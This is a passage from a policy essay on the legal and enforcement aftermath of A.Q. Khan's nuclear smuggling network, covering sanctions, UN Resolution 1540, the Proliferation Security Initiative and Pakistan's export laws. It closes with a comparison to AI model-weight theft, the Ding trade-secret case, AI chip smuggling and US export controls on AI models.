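Even when evidence reached another country, courts could not always give it full weight. Tahir answered questions for the German court through official channels, and Swiss prosecutors questioned him by telephone. He said that all the contractors had known their goods were for Libya's centrifuge programme. But the Swiss judges found no sign that anyone had formally placed him under a witness's obligations, so they could not treat his account as testimony. They had the same problem with a URENCO specialist's report for the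 German case, which concluded that the equipment was designed to make weapon-grade uranium.

Spreading the work among many people also helped each defendant at sentencing. The judges noted that such an operation needs so many participants that anyone who does not lead it has only a limited role. The leaders were Khan, whom Pakistan had pardoned, and Tahir, who was in Malaysia.

### The American sanctions of January 2009

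The United States could punish suppliers without proving a crime in court. On 12 January 2009, the State Department announced sanctions on 13 people and three companies in *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (State Department, 2009). Those sanctioned included Khan, Tahir, Alguadis, Griffin and Griffin's son Paul. Two of the companies were Turkish electrical firms. The official notice, *Nonproliferation Sanctions* (State Department, 2009), cites a law that requires such sanctions once the government determines that a foreigner has engaged in certain kinds of nuclear trade.

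The sanctions barred all 16 from doing business with the American government or American companies, according to The Himalayan Times' *US sanctions against Khan, nuclear aides*. The State Department hoped the sanctions would prevent further sales and warn others. It said it believed the network was no longer operating, Dawn reported, although an American official also said there were concerns that parts of it might still be active.

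The sanctions were the only formal punishment for Griffin, whom no court had tried. They gave him no trial at which to contest the evidence, which is a serious objection to using sanctions in place of prosecution. They were mostly symbolic for Khan, who was already under house arrest and had no obvious business with American companies. The department lifted the sanctions against Tahir nearly eleven years later, after considering his request (*Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request to Terminate Sanctions*, State Department, 2019).

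### Do such penalties deter?

The financial penalties alone would deter few people. An official expert found that the Tinners and their companies received 22.5 million francs for Tahir's orders between 1996 and October 2002. They paid about 9.3 million of this to suppliers, which left roughly 13.2 million for other costs and profit. The court confiscated only about 14,500 francs of the money from Tahir, taken from a bank account and the sale of a car. It also confiscated about 170,000 francs that had come from the Americans. Together with fines and court costs, the family lost about 380,000 francs, less than 2 percent of what it had received from Tahir.

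The judges could have ordered the family to pay the state a sum equal to the missing money. They agreed not to, partly because the money was so hard to trace after the government burned the files. Marco said his accounts had been among them.

How much the family earned is uncertain. Marco admitted to "a certain profit" but said that many investments had failed and that others had embezzled some of the money. Prison was the heavier penalty for the sons. Urs spent more than four years in custody, which few people would accept for a share of an uncertain profit. But in 1998 he had little reason to expect such a long detention, because courts had treated earlier suppliers lightly.

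Slebos is the clearest example of a light penalty failing to deter a supplier. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of sending an American oscilloscope to Pakistan through the United Arab Emirates. During the 1990s his companies still sent Pakistan an average of one shipment a week, and he ignored several official warnings. Breivik and Toft write that most of the middlemen active in the 1990s had already been investigated or convicted in the 1980s for supplying Pakistan.

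Some suppliers would have been hard to deter with any penalty. Geiges told the BBC in 2006, while awaiting trial, that he had known the equipment was for Libya. He was unrepentant and said the United States had no right to decide which countries could have nuclear weapons.

This evidence is biased because court records include only people the law failed to deter, not managers who turned down Khan's orders for fear of prosecution. Khan's buyers took the trouble to duplicate and disguise their orders, which suggests that refusals were fairly common.

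Penalties probably work best on established companies with a large legitimate business to protect. In December 2006 four executives of Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of precision measuring machines, pleaded guilty to exporting equipment illegally to Malaysia, and the company promised new safeguards. Inspectors had reportedly found some of its machines in Libya. A small trader who earned much of his income from Khan had less reason to stop. Penalties could not have deterred the staff at SCOPE if they did not know what they were making. In their case, a legal duty to check the customer would have been more useful than a longer sentence.

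A supplier may assume that a competitor will take any order it refuses. Punishment can change that supplier's mind, but only if the competitor also expects to be punished, and the chance of prosecution was low. By March 2006 the IAEA had traced the network to 30 companies in 30 countries. A year later, prosecutors in only eight countries had charged anyone. These figures do not give a rate of prosecution, because some of the companies were surely innocent, but a supplier could see that most countries were charging nobody.

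More sanctions would not necessarily have changed this. The Bush administration imposed nearly 300 penalties over unconventional weapons and missiles in eight years, according to Arms Control Today's *Bush Imposes Final Proliferation Sanctions*, but nobody knows how many sales they prevented. Banning traders from exporting after a first conviction might have done more. It would have ended Slebos's business with Pakistan in 1983, when he was still supplying only one country's bomb programme.

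## UN Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

Many of Khan's suppliers broke no law in the countries where they worked. The NPT binds only governments, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had passed export laws that covered the trade, so stricter enforcement there would have done little.

President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), an arrangement among willing governments to stop suspicious shipments, in Kraków on 31 May 2003. That September he asked the UN Security Council to make every country outlaw this kind of trade. The Council did so in Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after Khan's confession.

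The Bush administration made both proposals before the seizure of the BBC China, so neither was a response to the public scandal. Its officials were also worried about terrorists and North Korean missile sales, but they already knew a good deal about Khan's business with Libya, and the rules they proposed closely fit that trade.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) imposes three main duties on governments. They must not support any "non-State actor" trying to obtain, make or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-State actors to do these things, or to assist or finance such efforts. They must also control "related materials", which include equipment and technology that could be used to make such weapons.

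Resolution 1540's duty to control related materials matters most for a network like Khan's, which sold far more centrifuge parts than bomb designs. The requirements under this duty, set out in paragraph 3, address most of the weaknesses the network exploited.

| Weakness | What paragraph 3 requires |
|---|---|
| FDO let Khan take classified reports home, and nobody outside KRL supervised it closely | Measures to account for sensitive items and secure them |
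| Tahir arranged deals from Dubai between companies in other countries | Controls on brokering |
| His staff repackaged parts in Dubai and sent them on to Libya | Controls on transit, trans-shipment and re-export |
| Sellers' paperwork named a false recipient | End-user controls |
| Tahir paid the workshops | Controls on financing and services connected with exports |
| SCOPE exported centrifuge parts without breaking Malaysian law | Export-control laws with criminal or civil penalties |

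The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all UN members. Countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan and India, therefore have the same duties under the resolution as everyone else. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a British statement to the Council in March 2026, MacNaughtan called the resolution the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind.

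Resolution 1540 requires governments to have export controls, but only "recognizes the utility" of national lists of controlled goods. It requires "appropriate effective" laws without defining the phrase, so each government first judges for itself whether its laws are good enough. Its definition of related materials covers only goods that appear in treaties, supplier arrangements or national lists. A government could therefore let through an order like the one for Libya's workshop without violating the resolution, because much of that order may have been on no list.

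It is unclear whether Khan fits the resolution's definition of a non-State actor, which covers anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". If he acted alone, or with officers he had bribed, he was a non-State actor and the resolution would have obliged Pakistan to outlaw his sales. But if the government approved a barter of centrifuges for North Korean missiles, he could claim to have had lawful authority. Pakistan would still have had a duty to prevent proliferation, but the government would have had to enforce it against itself.

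### The committee and its renewals

The resolution set up the 1540 Committee, a body of the Security Council's fifteen members, at first for two years, and called on governments to report to it within six months. The Council extended the committee's mandate in 2006, 2008 and 2011. According to the committee, the Council added two short extensions in 2021 and 2022 while the committee finished an overdue review.

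Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), by an independent group that follows the Council, describes the negotiations over the next renewal of the 1540 Committee's mandate as difficult. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2663 on 30 November 2022, extending the mandate to 30 November 2032 and requiring a full review of implementation before December 2027.

The vote was unanimous, but members disagreed about how active the committee should be. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (2022), Britain and the United States complained that one member, which they did not name, had blocked a stronger text. Britain had wanted more on proliferation financing. Russia, a co-sponsor, praised all the members for their flexibility.

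The 1540 Committee studies each government's laws, records them in a standard table called a matrix, and matches governments that want help with those offering it. It has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone, and its experts visit a country only when invited. IAEA inspectors can collect physical evidence, as they did in Iran.

### Reporting and implementation in 2025 and 2026

By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee at least one report and eight had sent none, according to the committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The number had already reached 185 by March 2022, and Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) gave the same figure four years later.

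A first report can describe measures that a government only intends to take, so a high number of reports does not mean that the laws exist. Only 39 governments have gone further and submitted voluntary action plans, which set out what they still need to do. In South-East Asia, where SCOPE made its parts, only six of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN have export-control laws more than twenty years after the resolution, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Malaysia passed its law in 2010, six years after the resolution.

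The committee lists 46 countries and 20 international organisations willing to help, but it received only five new requests in 2025, so a lack of offers does not seem to be the main obstacle. Some governments may have more urgent problems than a possible centrifuge shipment, and others may lack the staff to work out what to ask for. In November 2024 the committee revised its matching procedure to make it faster, but Council members still complained in March 2026 about limited access to technical assistance. Offers on the committee's website may therefore not always lead to practical help.

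The committee has also been short of people. In March 2026 it had no chair because Council members were still negotiating who would lead their committees, so the United States gave the annual briefing. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. In August 2025, the committee was still working on a programme for the period ending in January 2026 (1540 Committee, 2025).

Part of the trouble is that the experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects. In November 2025 the United States, which wants the committee to supervise the experts less closely, complained that one member's opposition had kept them away from regional meetings. Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly and accuses others of trying to expand their role. Russia has a point that the experts work for the committee, but letting one government keep them away from a training event makes it harder to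 help countries that have asked for advice.

The 1540 Committee has made some progress. In 2025 it approved its first technical guide, a voluntary guide to export controls that covers legislation, licensing and control lists, according to the 1540 Committee (2025). By March 2026, 157 governments had named an official as a point of contact, one more than in November. The committee's experts have also begun updating the matrices for the 2027 review. At a Council meeting in August 2025, reported by the United Nations, South Korea asked the committee to consider whether the matrix template, last revised in 2017, had kept up with new technology.

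### How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) grew out of a failure to stop a weapons shipment at sea. In December 2002, Spanish forces boarded the So San, a freighter carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. They could lawfully board the ship because it was flying no flag, but no rule of international law prohibited the sale, and the United States let the missiles continue to Yemen.

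Eleven governments agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles in Paris on 4 September 2003. The commitments are political, not legal. Governments that endorse the statement undertake to:

- stop transfers of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods to or from states and non-state actors "of proliferation concern"
- share information about suspicious shipments quickly
- strengthen their own laws where necessary
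- search suspect ships in their ports and waters, board suspect ships under their own flag, and seriously consider letting other governments board them
- inspect suspect aircraft that land on their territory, and refuse overflight to others

The PSI has no headquarters, budget or founding treaty. Officials meet, run exercises and build contacts they can use in an emergency. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles, including those of most of the places where Khan's network did business: Switzerland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and, since 2014, Malaysia. Libya has also endorsed them, but South Africa, Pakistan, India and China have not.

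The Proliferation Security Initiative's principles give nobody new powers on the high seas, where a ship is normally under the sole authority of the country whose flag it flies. Warships may board a foreign ship without permission in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or slave trading, but not for carrying centrifuge parts. Even in a country's coastal waters, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage that limits when the authorities can stop them.

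The United States has tried to speed up permission to board foreign ships by signing agreements with eleven countries, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Those three register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials who ask to board a ship may assume consent if Liberia does not answer within two hours. Liberia keeps primary jurisdiction over its ships, so permission to search a ship does not automatically allow the United States to keep the cargo or prosecute the crew.

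A 2005 protocol to a maritime safety convention also made it a crime to carry certain weapons and nuclear goods by sea. It has been in force since 2010, but it applies only between countries that have joined it, and boarding a ship still requires the flag state's consent.

Most useful searches happen in port, where customs officers have legal authority and the equipment to unload a container. A warship's crew can hardly search the bottom of a stack at sea. A smuggler can still choose a ship whose flag state is slow to cooperate and a route with no stop in a participating country. The PSI would also have had little effect on the flights between Pakistan and North Korea. China borders both countries and has not endorsed its principles, so a plane could fly between them without crossing any participant's airspace. The Pakistani C-130s that apparently carried missiles were also government aircraft,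 which other states may not normally search without permission.

### Was the BBC China seizure a PSI operation?

Bush administration officials often cited the BBC China as proof that the initiative worked. The claim has some basis. Germany and Italy, which helped divert the ship, were among the eleven founding participants. The seizure came a month after the Paris meeting, and the principles recommend searching ships in a cooperative country's port, as happened here.

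John Wolf, who was in charge of non-proliferation at the State Department at the time, later said that the operation was separate from the PSI. The chronology supports him, since American and British officials had decided to act against the network by early 2003, before Bush announced the initiative. They knew about the shipment because the CIA had informants inside the network. The German owner agreed to send the ship to Taranto, where Italian officials could search it under powers they already had. The ship's flag state, Antigua and Barbuda, did not sign a boarding agreement with Washington until 2010.

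The seizure was probably an intelligence operation that used methods the PSI was also promoting. It illustrates why governments wanted an arrangement like the PSI, but it is poor evidence that the PSI changed the outcome. The recent commitments in Paris may have made German and Italian officials quicker to agree, but no published evidence shows that the officials would have refused without them.

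### Should the Security Council make laws for everyone?

Governments usually accept new duties by negotiating and joining a treaty. In Resolution 1540, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council instead ordered nearly two hundred governments to change their criminal law. The five permanent members, who could veto any text, all had nuclear weapons. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, argued during the debate that the Council had no right to legislate for the world, but Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution.

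The drafting gives this objection some support. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes the text as evolving from a counter-proliferation initiative into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. China, for instance, had a reference to interdiction removed. The resolution calls on governments to take "cooperative action" against trafficking, consistent with international law, so it does not authorise the searches that the PSI encourages.

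A treaty would have taken years, and the countries where Khan's traders worked could have declined to join. Pakistan, for example, had stayed outside the NPT for more than three decades. The Security Council also had a precedent from 2001, when it ordered all governments to criminalise the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 leaves each government to draft its own laws and does not alter any country's rights under the NPT.

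The objection has weakened since 2004. Nearly every government has reported to the committee, and the Council renewed the committee's mandate unanimously in 2022. India, which had also been uneasy about the Council's role, voted for the renewal and said full implementation had become far more important since the original resolution. Some resistance remains in disputes over the experts. China said at the same meeting that the committee should respect governments' leading role in setting priorities and protect developing countries' right to peaceful technology. These concerns are reasonable, but they make it harder for the committee to press a government whose controls are weak.

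### Can the new rules stop a shipment?

Even a country with good export laws needs officials who can recognise sensitive goods. Malaysia's nuclear licensing specialists did not recognise SCOPE's parts as centrifuge components, so they would not have known to stop the export even if a better law had given them the power to do so.

Private companies can do some of the checking. UNODA reports that the logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against UN, American and European sanctions lists. Such screening helps catch traders whom governments have already identified. Tahir's shipments would probably have passed in 2003, because he was not yet under American sanctions and the manifest listed "used machine parts". Screening works better when exporters must also explain who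 will use an unusual part and why.

Officials at a Japanese–Philippine forum in Manila that month accepted that licensing procedures and lists were no longer enough to judge export controls by. They gave equal weight to how early a government spotted risks and how thoroughly companies followed their own procedures. The committee's figures on reports and action plans are of little use in judging either.

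The PSI's results are even harder to judge, because participants publish no regular count of interceptions. In May 2005 Condoleezza Rice said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months, but she gave few details. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those efforts depended on the initiative, or whether the goods were centrifuge parts or something much less important.

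Officials reply that publicity would endanger their sources. They were right about the BBC China, since only a few people knew about that shipment. But that risk justifies delaying publication or leaving out names, not withholding annual totals indefinitely. Even a published total would not show what share of shipments was stopped, because nobody knows how many got through. Despite informants inside the network, the search of the BBC China missed a container of P-2 parts and a consignment for Libya's workshop.

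Interception also depends on knowing which container to open. Allison and Herzog write that the exposure of the network and of Libya's programme led to new ways of combining trade and shipping data, but that advances in detection have tended to come only after a crisis. The PSI can help a government act quickly on a warning, but it cannot supply the warning or stop a trader who emails drawings instead of shipping parts. Resolution 1540 does cover technology, so a government that discovers such a transfer can prosecute the trader.

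### Pakistan since 2004

Pakistan is the hardest test of these measures because Khan ran a state laboratory and did not have to evade his own country's export controls as a private trader would. In September 2004, five months after the resolution, Pakistan's parliament passed an export-control act covering goods and technology related to nuclear and biological weapons and their delivery systems. Offenders face up to 14 years in prison and the loss of property. The government later published control lists based on those of the main supplier groups and set up a licensing division in the foreign ministry.

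The act applies to Pakistani citizens and people in the state's service, at home and abroad. It clearly improves on the 2000 notice, which exempted agencies under the defence ministry. Under the act, Khan would have needed a licence for his sales, and officers who helped him could have faced prosecution too.

A prosecutor might not have dared to bring such a case. Pakistan protected Khan in 2004 because he was a national hero and knew too much about senior officers, not because it lacked a criminal offence to charge him with. The foreign ministry's division would also have to stand up to the military over nuclear exports. It is encouraging that no transfer like those to Iran, Libya or North Korea has become public since the law passed, but the earlier sales also stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

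The law covers exports from Pakistan but does not restrain Pakistan's own buyers abroad. In January 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five men accused of using a front company in Rawalpindi to obtain American goods for Pakistan's nuclear programme. If the charges are true, Pakistan was still using one of the methods from which Khan's export business had grown.

At the Pakistani government's request, a team from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service visited Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October 2026, the first such mission to the country. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, the team judged Pakistan's security arrangements for nuclear sites and material to be "robust". The team also recommended improvements.

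Physical protection means guarding material and buildings against theft and sabotage. The seven-member team, led by a former head of Morocco's nuclear safety authority, examined the relevant laws and regulations and met officials from the nuclear regulator, which hosted the mission, and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. It visited one site, the closed Karachi reactor, where it saw decommissioning work and spent fuel storage.

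The team did not inspect Pakistan's weapons facilities, which would include the enrichment plant at Kahuta. The published findings also do not cover brokering, export licences or control over centrifuge drawings. The review mainly concerned the duty under Resolution 1540 to protect nuclear material, whereas Khan's sales exposed failures in controlling exports and technology. Guards and fences protect well against outside thieves, but much less well against the head of a laboratory who can authorise shipments himself.

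Rakesh Sood, a former Indian envoy on non-proliferation, told NDTV that Pakistan needed "such certificates" because of its history. India has an interest in doubting Pakistan's security, but the mission's scope was narrow regardless of Indian opinion. The reviewers included an expert from China, and Pakistani experts had joined the same kind of mission to China earlier in 2026, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to nuclear safety, security at IAEA Board of Governors* (2026). Such exchanges are normal in peer review and are no reason to dismiss the findings.

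The review is reassuring about the security of Pakistan's civilian nuclear material. But to show that another Khan could not sell centrifuges, Pakistan would have to let outsiders check KRL's controls over centrifuge parts, such as whether its stock matches its records and whether a director can release parts without an independent signature. A country with a secret weapons programme is unlikely to agree to that, and Resolution 1540 does not give the committee power to require it.

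## Comparison with the theft of AI model weights

Khan stole drawings, which Pakistan needed years to turn into working machines. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copies them gets a finished product that can run on suitable hardware. The parallels with Khan that follow are inferences, not published findings, except where a named source compares AI with nuclear technology.

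### Why stolen weights matter

Most of the expense of an AI model comes before anyone uses it. The American research institute RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which he might work out from the weights themselves. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At half a cent, $78 million would buy about 12 trillion words of output.

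The thief would also escape the developer's supervision. The AI company Anthropic, for example, monitors use of its Fable 5 model and keeps customers' data for 30 days to detect and shut down misuse. It could not do this with a stolen copy running on the thief's computers.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that advanced models could support military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. RAND acknowledges a lively debate about how far to secure models, if at all, and guarding one copy of a model is pointless if its developer has published the model.

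Stolen weights probably lose their value faster than centrifuge designs do. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a rival could match a two-year-old stolen model with one-eighth of the computing power needed to train it. By contrast, Iran was still installing centrifuges based on 1970s designs in 2007. But a stolen model that can help with a cyberattack can still do harm after better models appear, so a thief who wants to do damage may care little about its age.

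### Insiders

RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time. A Meta language model leaked in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Meta had been giving its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the likely source was someone outside the company who had legitimate access, like Khan, who worked for a URENCO subcontractor.

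RAND proposed five security levels for weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 2 skilled opportunists, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' highest-priority operations. Khan would have been a level 3 threat when he joined FDO. Once he had offered his services to Bhutto, he could expect a government's help, but Pakistan was not a leading power in espionage in 1974, so he would probably fall between levels 3 and 4.

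Several of the measures RAND called urgent would have made Khan's copying harder. RAND wanted companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access and set up programmes to detect insider threats. FDO, by contrast, had let Khan take classified reports home.

RAND found in 2024 that leading companies had not fully adopted the measures it considered urgent, though they could introduce most of them within about a year. It thought no one could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary defences might take five years to develop.

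Later evidence suggests some progress, mainly at the lower levels. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3, requiring two people to authorise access to weights and limiting the flow of data out of the systems that held them. However, the standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders like Khan, who was a trusted specialist with a government behind him.

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined how to protect know-how, also using five security levels. They wrote that most leading developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels and could probably start on level 3, but that levels 4 and 5 might need government help. This is a cautious judgement about the industry, not an audit of any company, so it is weak evidence of how well a particular laboratory would stop an insider.

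Khan's drawings fitted in a bag, whereas the weights of leading AI models are very large files, which helps the defender. RAND notes that they run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to detect or prevent, and suggests physical limits on how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabit per second, for example, one terabyte would take about 93 days to leave. This would not stop an employee who could copy the weights to a storage device and carry it out, so a company also has to control who can get near the machines.

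#### The Ding case

The best-documented recent insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but the case did not involve model weights.

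While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

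| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | A jury convicts Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets |
| 20 August | Judge Vince Chhabria overturns the espionage convictions but upholds the others |
| 1 September | He sentences Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release |
| 19 October | The State Department imposes sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies |

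Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The Justice Department is appealing that ruling, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

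NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the prison term was short but exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, because Chhabria thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement.

The sanctions that followed, like those on Khan's associates in 2009, required no new trial. They also covered Ding's alleged backers, including MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that the State Department said had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

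The case resembles Khan's in its timing and in the difficulty of proof. Ding began copying about three years after Google hired him, and Khan first wrote to Bhutto more than two years after joining FDO, so a background check at hiring would probably have missed both men's later plans. Prosecutors could show what Ding took more easily than whom he meant to help, and the Dutch working group could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had passed secrets to a foreign power.

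At sentencing, Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". He had earlier described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If both descriptions are fair, stealing thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies took more persistence than skill.

Ding's case is closer to Khan's than a theft of weights would be, because Ding took information about how to build and run something. Zhisuan would still have needed chips, engineers and money to use it. This kind of knowledge is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of obtaining it through human sources and weak internal procedures.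 If companies secure their weights, thieves will have more reason to target engineers.

### Intermediaries

A thief can send model weights over the internet without using trading companies, as Khan's network did in Dubai. The closest parallel to Khan's intermediaries is found in the trade in AI chips, which a government might want to train its own models or run stolen ones. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips to China, and smugglers have tried to get around the restrictions.

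In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into exports of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty that October. According to court documents, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The company received more than $50 million from China.

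In March 2026, prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, charging three people linked to the American server manufacturer Supermicro, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing advanced chips to China. They did not charge the company. According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. These are allegations, whereas Hsu admitted his crimes.

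| | Khan's network | Operation Gatekeeper | Supermicro case, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated recipient | False end users | Customers in the United States or in countries such as Taiwan and Thailand | A company in South-East Asia |
| Disguise | Repackaging in Dubai; "used machine parts" on the ship's manifest | New labels with an invented brand; paperwork for ordinary computer parts | Unmarked boxes for the real servers; thousands of dummy servers to show inspectors |
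| Destination | Libya | China and Hong Kong | China |

The methods in the table are very similar. In each case the exporter's paperwork named an acceptable customer, and someone further along the route changed the packaging or the destination. If prosecutors are right, the dummy servers show how a smuggler can defeat even an inspection at the customer's address. To catch the fraud, an inspector has to check that the machines work and that their serial numbers match, not just count them.

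The role of the manufacturers was different. The managers of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, could plausibly say they did not know what they were making. Companies that make or sell H200 servers know what the product is, but it can be unclear who will use it, as it was with Emerson's inverters.

Chips also come from far fewer sources. Khan could divide an order among workshops in several countries, and Tahir could move production from Turkey to Malaysia. A smuggler can't have Nvidia's chips made elsewhere, and has to obtain them from Nvidia's output or settle for something else. This should make chips easier to control than centrifuge parts, but Nvidia sells so many to legitimate customers that a large diversion can still be a small share of its sales.

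Political decisions can also change what counts as smuggling. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to approved customers in China. Hsu's exports were still illegal because he had no licence, but a government that relaxes a restriction while prosecuting people for breaking it has a harder time persuading other countries to enforce it.

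### Supplier controls

In January 2025, the United States adopted an export control on model weights themselves. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created a new category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that freely published weights were exempt, and that the wider rule imposed security conditions on storing advanced models in riskier countries.

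Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had only started the process of rescinding the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the rule remained legally in effect, and the department should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, by contrast, describes the rule as rescinded.

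In May 2026, the control on weights, Category 4E091, was written into the rules but not enforced. Exporting governments did intend to apply the 1974 trigger list, but it covered enrichment in a single vague line, while Category 4E091 was much more specific. Neither could have stopped a theft, because a thief would not apply for an export licence. A control on weights could still stop a company from sending them to an unsafe data centre abroad, and it could give prosecutors a charge to bring against someone who sent a stolen copy overseas.

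#### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls in a new way, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not exclude only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

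Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge it.

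Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

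The order's legality is doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, and that access to the weights themselves would probably count as a transfer of technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

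The distinction between having access to a model and having its weights has a close equivalent in enrichment. A power company can buy reactor fuel from URENCO without learning how its centrifuges work, and URENCO can stop deliveries if it becomes suspicious. Someone who steals the designs no longer needs URENCO. The June order restricted a service, so it is weak evidence of how well governments could control stolen weights.

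An AI service is an imperfect equivalent of reactor fuel because a rival can use its answers to extract the model's capabilities, whereas nobody can reconstruct a centrifuge by studying the fuel it produced. The rival sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign companies, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

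American law lets officials impose a licence requirement by writing to one company, even if the product is not on any control list. British officials had no such power when Emerson first sold inverters to Pakistan. But the American power also let the Commerce Department withdraw a product from customers worldwide in one evening, on evidence that the product's maker disputed.

### Do chips play the part of centrifuge parts?

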